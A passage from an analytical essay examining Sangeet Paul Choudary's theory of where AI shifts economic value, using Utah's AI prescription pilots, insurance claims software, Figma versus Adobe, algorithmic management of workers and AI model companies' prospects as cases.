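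Nolla's $4.99 price doesn't cover much of a doctor's time either. At an assumed $150 an hour, it pays for two minutes and leaves nothing for the company's other costs. Nolla can afford to take responsibility for every prescription only if physicians review few of the cases and errors are rare or inexpensive.

The doctors may still have enough work. Nolla hopes its app will free dermatologists to see higher-risk patients, including people at risk of skin cancer. Choudary described a similar division of work in customer support in This Week Health's *2026 AI Power Shifts with Reid Stephan and Sangeet Paul Choudary* (2026). He said that if AI handles the simple 80% of queries, people fill the gaps it leaves, which he distinguished from being augmented by it. A dermatologist with a long waiting list could benefit from this arrangement, but a physician who checks a weekly sample of acne prescriptions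 has much less bargaining power.

Doctors may also get more of the blame. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Shefali Patil, who studies how organisations hold people to account, says that health care organisations push doctors to rely on AI without direct support in using it, and that doctors risk burnout while society decides whom to hold accountable. A hospital could leave a doctor responsible for the AI's decisions without paying the doctor more.

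### When the law changes

This exposes a weakness in the auditor example. The law makes the right to sign off scarce, and legislators or regulators can change the law. When Doctronic's pilot started, a human doctor still had to issue the first prescription. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note by the law firm Quarles, listed this limit among the policy's key elements. Ten months later, Utah had lifted it for mild and moderate acne.

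The state did so by contract, because its AI office can grant companies limited relief from state rules. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, had said the earlier pilot amounted to "giving something that is not human a medical license".

Choudary gave the interview before Nolla's pilot began, so his answer to this objection has to be inferred. He said that established firms have a significant opportunity if they have structural constraints that "do not simply get wiped out", and that it is important to know when those constraints let them keep value. He would probably say that Utah removed a constraint and that doctors could expect to lose the value attached to it. That answer would fit his theory, but it makes the auditor's future depend on regulators' decisions, and being good at spotting bottlenecks does not help much in predicting those decisions.

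Slow-moving law can also fail to protect incumbents. In the same interview, Choudary drew on the book *Power and Progress* to argue that companies often profit from a new technology while regulation is still designed for the old one. His example was copyright law, because lawmakers never expected a machine to transform a work so thoroughly that nobody could trace the result back to it. Outdated law hurts copywriters whose work is used to train models, even though it helps auditors by keeping their signatures necessary.

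The Utah pilots suggest which protections may go first. Nolla treats adults with mild or moderate acne from a short list of creams and gels, and a patient who reacts badly can usually stop using them. Doctronic's pilot excluded painkillers, injectable drugs and medicines for ADHD. Anaesthesia is much harder to hand over because a mistake can kill within minutes. Audits fall in between. An error may take years to surface, and much of the loss may fall on investors who didn't choose the auditor. That gives legislators a reason to keep requiring a human signature, even if the company paying for the audit would do without one.

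Utah's change may also conflict with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained in July that states traditionally oversee medical professionals while the federal government regulates medical technology. Doctronic's executives told the newspaper that they consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state control, but wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. If the FDA decides that such systems need its approval, that approval would become a new structural constraint that protects the company holding it, but it wouldn't restore the need for a doctor's signature.

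## Integration and control of workflows: insurance claims, design software and AI model companies

A firm can become hard to replace, even without any legal privilege, if other people's work has to pass through it. In *AI's Big Payoff Is Coordination, Not Automation* (*Harvard Business Review*, February 2026), Choudary argues that AI can dramatically cut what he calls "translation" costs, the obstacles that keep teams, tools and data from working together.

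In The OSVerse interview, he compared this with two more familiar stories about AI. Predictive AI makes forecasts cheap and generative AI makes text and images cheap, and people then use far more of them. He uses "translation" to cover software formats as well as human languages, as when an architect's program saves a building in a format that the contractor's program can't open. In *The 'bento box' guide to the Reshuffle of professional services* (2025), he writes that lawyers and auditors still combine scattered data by hand. The Manuscrypts review of *Reshuffle* mentions Ramp, a company that used AI to turn customer support conversations into podcasts for other departments, which reduced meetings and reports.

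### Working together without a standard

Choudary says that, until now, separate parties have mostly coordinated by agreeing on a standard, as shipping and rail companies did with the container, or by following one that someone powerful imposed. Qi's review of *Reshuffle* gives the example of Walmart, which was big enough to make its suppliers use barcodes. Choudary's "coordination without consensus" is a third way, in which everyone keeps their own format and AI translates between them.

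Suppose ten firms each use a different format. Linking every pair directly takes 45 translators (10 × 9 ÷ 2). A common standard takes only ten, one for each firm, but all ten firms have to accept it. An AI service in the middle also needs just ten connections, and no firm has to change anything. But exchanges between the firms then go through whoever runs the service.

Choudary sees this happening in construction, where Autodesk and Bentley sell design software with incompatible formats. New AI companies offer builders a single view of a project, whatever software each team uses, rather than trying to beat Autodesk at design. He expects that once enough builders rely on that view, the AI companies will start dictating terms to the design software makers. They would coordinate the work without consensus at first, then eventually impose a standard, much as Walmart did.

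This fills a gap in Choudary's theory. He tells firms to leave any business that AI makes cheap, and he says AI makes translation cheap. If any start-up can translate between Autodesk and Bentley files, competition should drive the price towards zero. A firm can keep making money from translation only if it has something its rivals lack, such as data they can't get or customers who would find it hard to leave.

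### Tractable and CCC

The book takes its example from insurance, where CCC Intelligent Solutions sells software that American insurers and repair shops use to write and exchange estimates for damaged cars. Tractable, a British company founded in 2014, trains AI to assess damage from photographs. Fortune (2021) reported that a funding round had valued Tractable at $1 billion, and Carrier Management (2022) reported that Tractable had partnerships with more than a third of the world's top 100 insurers, including GEICO and The Hartford.

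In a conventional claim, an appraiser inspects the car and enters the damaged parts into an estimating program, which looks up prices and labour times. The insurer and the garage can then negotiate from the same list. With Tractable, the driver photographs the damage on a phone, and Tractable's AI assesses which parts need work and how badly they are damaged. The driver then gets a repair estimate or learns that the car is a write-off. A simple claim can go through with hardly any human work. The first such "touchless" claim was in October 2020, according to FF News.

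Choudary thinks shared standards lose their power because AI may make them unnecessary. A photograph of a damaged car can be taken without first agreeing on a format. If AI can turn it into whatever each company's system requires, the insurer and the garage no longer need to use the same estimating program, and the program's owner loses some of its hold over them.

But a photograph of a crumpled door doesn't show what a replacement costs or how long it takes to fit. For its North American service, Tractable combined its image analysis with an estimating system and repair data from Mitchell, another established supplier, according to FF News. For damaged homes, it connected to Xactimate, a leading estimating platform owned by Verisk (2023), which said the deal expanded its "claims ecosystem". Tractable's *AI solutions for Insurers* advertises that the product works with most of the platforms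 insurers already use. In these deals, AI changed how damage information enters the estimating systems, which the established companies continued to supply.

The two firms have also gone to court. According to Carrier Management, CCC alleged that a Tractable employee used a false identity to license CCC's estimating software and reach proprietary data, which Tractable denies. In March 2024, Tractable took its own legal action against CCC, complaining that the American collision and insurance business had been "blocked from working with the technologies its participants need". Both disputes are about access. An AI that can read any format still needs access to the data, so coordination without consensus may still depend on the incumbent's permission.

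As with the consultancy report, the saving should go to whoever is hardest to replace. That could be the few owners of good repair data, or Tractable if it reads photographs much better than anyone else. CCC also uses AI, which makes it less likely that the saving will go to Tractable. CCC executive Marc Fredman discussed the subject in Emerj's *How AI is Orchestrating the Insurance Supply Chain*.

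### A burger chain without an owner for quality

Separate firms can exchange information well and still produce a bad product. According to the Manuscrypts reviewer, MrBeast's burger chain failed this way.

If ordering, cooking and delivery each go right 95% of the time, all three go right for only 86% of orders (0.95³). About one customer in seven then has something to complain about, even though every supplier has a 95% record. With better software, MrBeast could find out about the cold burgers sooner, but he still couldn't retrain a cook who works for somebody else. The cook's employer has little reason to do it either, because the burgers are sold under MrBeast's name.

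Choudary told The OSVerse that problems of this kind mean a firm has to own the entire production system if it wants to guarantee an outcome rather than just deliver an output. For example, an electric car's useful range depends on the battery, the charger and the charging network, so a manufacturer that improves only the car may not help the driver much.

This seems to conflict with coordination without consensus, which is meant to let separate firms work together. The two ideas are compatible if translation solves the information problem and ownership solves the incentive problem. Even then, a firm may not need outright ownership. In CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, Choudary explained that Shein asks a network of manufacturing partners to make 50 to 100 units of a new design, then orders more if they sell. Factories that want the next order have a reason to do what Shein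 asks.

### Figma and Adobe

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, is Choudary's example of an established company that reacted quickly and still lost ground. In the early 2010s it switched from selling software licences to subscriptions, and business schools now teach the change as a success. But Adobe struggled against Figma, a newer design tool that runs in the cloud. In *The slow incumbent fallacy*, an October 2025 post, Choudary argues that such companies often fail because they move fast in the wrong direction.

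Choudary says Adobe kept the file as its unit of value. Designers could store files online and colleagues could comment on them, but the files still belonged to the design department. Figma's unit was the element, such as a button or a logo, which a company keeps in a central library and reuses everywhere. If a company has 200 designs containing the same button and wants to make it green, someone can change it once in the library instead of 200 times in separate files.

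The library also holds the company's rules for how its products should look, which designers used to keep in their heads. Marketing, sales and product staff can therefore work on a design without a designer checking everything they do. Choudary argues that this brought Figma into other departments' workflows and gave it access to their budgets.

He gives no sales or usage figures, and his claim that Adobe can't follow Figma "no matter what" it does goes beyond his evidence. Adobe tried to buy Figma. According to a later assessment on Stratechery's *Figma* page, Adobe would still like to own Figma but was much better placed to do without it because of Adobe's image generator, Firefly.

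Figma is a good example of integration, but not of coordination without consensus, because it works only if everyone in a company agrees to keep designs in the same library. Choudary thinks AI now threatens that arrangement. He calls Figma "sort of an AI migrant" and says Anthropic can infer connections between design elements. A carefully organised library is worth less if a model can search disorganised old files and recognise the same button in 200 of them.

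Stratechery takes nearly the opposite view. It considers Figma well placed for AI, provided the company moves quickly, because its product works as an operating system for design. A model that can find all 200 buttons still needs a record of which version the customer has approved, and many companies keep that record in Figma. To displace Figma, Anthropic would have to become the place where people record such decisions, which is harder than recognising buttons.

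### Below the algorithm

Whoever controls a workflow usually has some control over the people in it. Choudary says people who build, train and improve algorithms work "above the algorithm", while people who take their assignments from software work "below" it. An Uber data scientist is well paid, partly in shares, but a driver has to accept the fare the software sets. *Worried AI is going to take your job?* gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software directs workers' every action and the system's owner keeps the gains from their increased productivity.

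In an invented example, a warehouse worker earns $20 an hour and picks 100 items, which costs the company 20 cents an item. Better software raises that to 130 items an hour. At the old rate, 130 items would have cost $26, but the wage is still $20, so the company saves $6 an hour. Competition may force it to pass some of the $6 on to shoppers. The worker is unlikely to get any of it, because a new recruit could soon follow the software's instructions equally well.

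Skilled office workers can end up in the same position. On CXOTalk, Choudary said a reader in online advertising had told him that experienced specialists in her field trained the algorithms by working alongside them for years. Much of their knowledge of how to allocate the work passed into the software, and the remaining jobs slipped below the algorithm.

Qi criticises the book for treating coordination as a fairly neutral force and leaving imbalances of power "underexplored". That is a little harsh on Choudary's work in general. On the podcast Keen On America, he described the divide between people above and below the algorithm as the critical inequality of our time, ahead of the traditional one between capital and labour. But his own examples suggest that the traditional divide still matters a lot. The data scientist does well partly because of the shares, and in the warehouse the gains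 go to the owner. Choudary told CXOTalk that AI will shift a lot of income from labour to capital and that governments need new ways to tax and redistribute it, though he didn't propose any.

Choudary's advice to workers is also limited by the number of jobs above the algorithm. If ten engineers can run the software that directs a thousand pickers, most of the pickers can't move into those jobs, however well they understand the system.

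### Does control become more central?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) addresses power more directly. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot. For example, a café manager knows things about the neighbourhood's tastes that head office doesn't. If the manager can't pass that knowledge on, it is efficient for the manager to own the café, because an owner has more reason to keep learning about the customers.

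AI weakens the argument in two ways. It can turn much of what the manager knows into data that head office can hold, and it lets head office handle data from many more cafés at once. Suppose there are N cafés and head office can process information from K of them. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when head office runs the cafés together, and let α be the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could get without head office. Once local knowledge can move, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is certain to produce more value if

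λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if head office can process only five cafés, but 1.25 is enough if AI lets it process all ten. Coordination that makes effort 50% more valuable would then justify central ownership, which the condition doesn't guarantee when head office can process only five.

They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their evidence includes Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a computer system to tell shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers have also raised their market share from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this happened before generative AI, so it is better evidence about information technology in general, and mergers probably account for part of the retailers' growth in market share.

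Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge forces in the other direction. Local people may still be better at handling rare situations for which little data exists, and the law may require a human decision. AI could also give the cafés head office's knowledge. This is closer to the hopeful side of *Reshuffle*. According to *Worried AI is going to take your job?*, falling coordination costs let innovation spread "without central control", and small teams can do what used to take a large organisation.

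Both could happen at once if many more small firms start up and all depend on the same few platforms. In the café model, head office gains control by owning the cafés. Uber has control without owning the cars because it holds the information about who wants a ride and where, and the drivers pay for the vehicles. Choudary explains this kind of control better than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do, but they are better on its effect on skills. They warn that people will have less reason to invest in expertise as decisions move to the centre. The case of the advertising specialists who trained their own replacements seems to support this.

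### The Cisco of this revolution?

Choudary also applied the theory to the AI industry in a Keen On America interview, which seems to date from autumn 2025 because he discussed the preview of OpenAI's Pulse assistant, released that September. He predicted that power would concentrate in infrastructure companies, such as the chip designer Nvidia, and in companies that control customers' workflows, probably Microsoft or Google. He said the models in between were already becoming a commodity, so OpenAI risked becoming "the Cisco of this revolution" unless it moved into workflows.

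Cisco made much of the equipment that carried the early internet. In 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company, and then its shares fell more than 80%. The company survived and made money, but businesses such as Google and Amazon, which used the network to reach customers, later became worth far more.

In the July 2026 interview, Choudary added a reason to expect models to become cheap. He thinks American companies try to make money from the model itself, while Chinese companies treat it as an input to robotics and manufacturing. A company that profits from robots can afford to give its model away, and every company that sells models then has to compete with a free one.

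Anthropic's IPO looks like strong evidence against Choudary's argument. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company sold shares at $83 each on 19 November and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors evidently don't expect it to end up like Cisco.

However, a share price reflects the profit investors expect, and investors in 2000 expected a lot from Cisco. Investors haven't settled on a value for Anthropic. Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune in December 2026 that its shares fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to another Fortune article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). If the number of shares stayed the same, the company's value rose from under $1.5 trillion to nearly $2.2 trillion in about two weeks.

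The price investors put on a model company also doesn't show which part of its business will earn the profit. One company might sell access to its model at a large markup, while another sells access at cost and makes its money from a coding assistant that engineers use all day. If investors expect the same profits from both, the two are worth the same, but only the first would be evidence against Choudary's argument. Anthropic sells both model access and finished tools, and Choudary sees it as a threat to Figma.

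OpenAI was already moving in both directions he recommended. In October 2025 it launched apps inside ChatGPT and a huge infrastructure build-out, as Altman discussed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* covers the company's competition with Microsoft, which is closer to customers, and with its supplier Nvidia. Slower growth at OpenAI would fit Choudary's warning, but if models were simply becoming a commodity, Anthropic should have suffered too.

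The word "unless" makes Choudary's forecast hard to refute. It would be right if OpenAI moved into workflows and did well, or if it stayed where it is and did badly. It would be wrong if a company earned high profits for years by selling only model access to customers who could easily switch to another model. Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts, which could help settle the question if they report earnings from model access and finished products separately.
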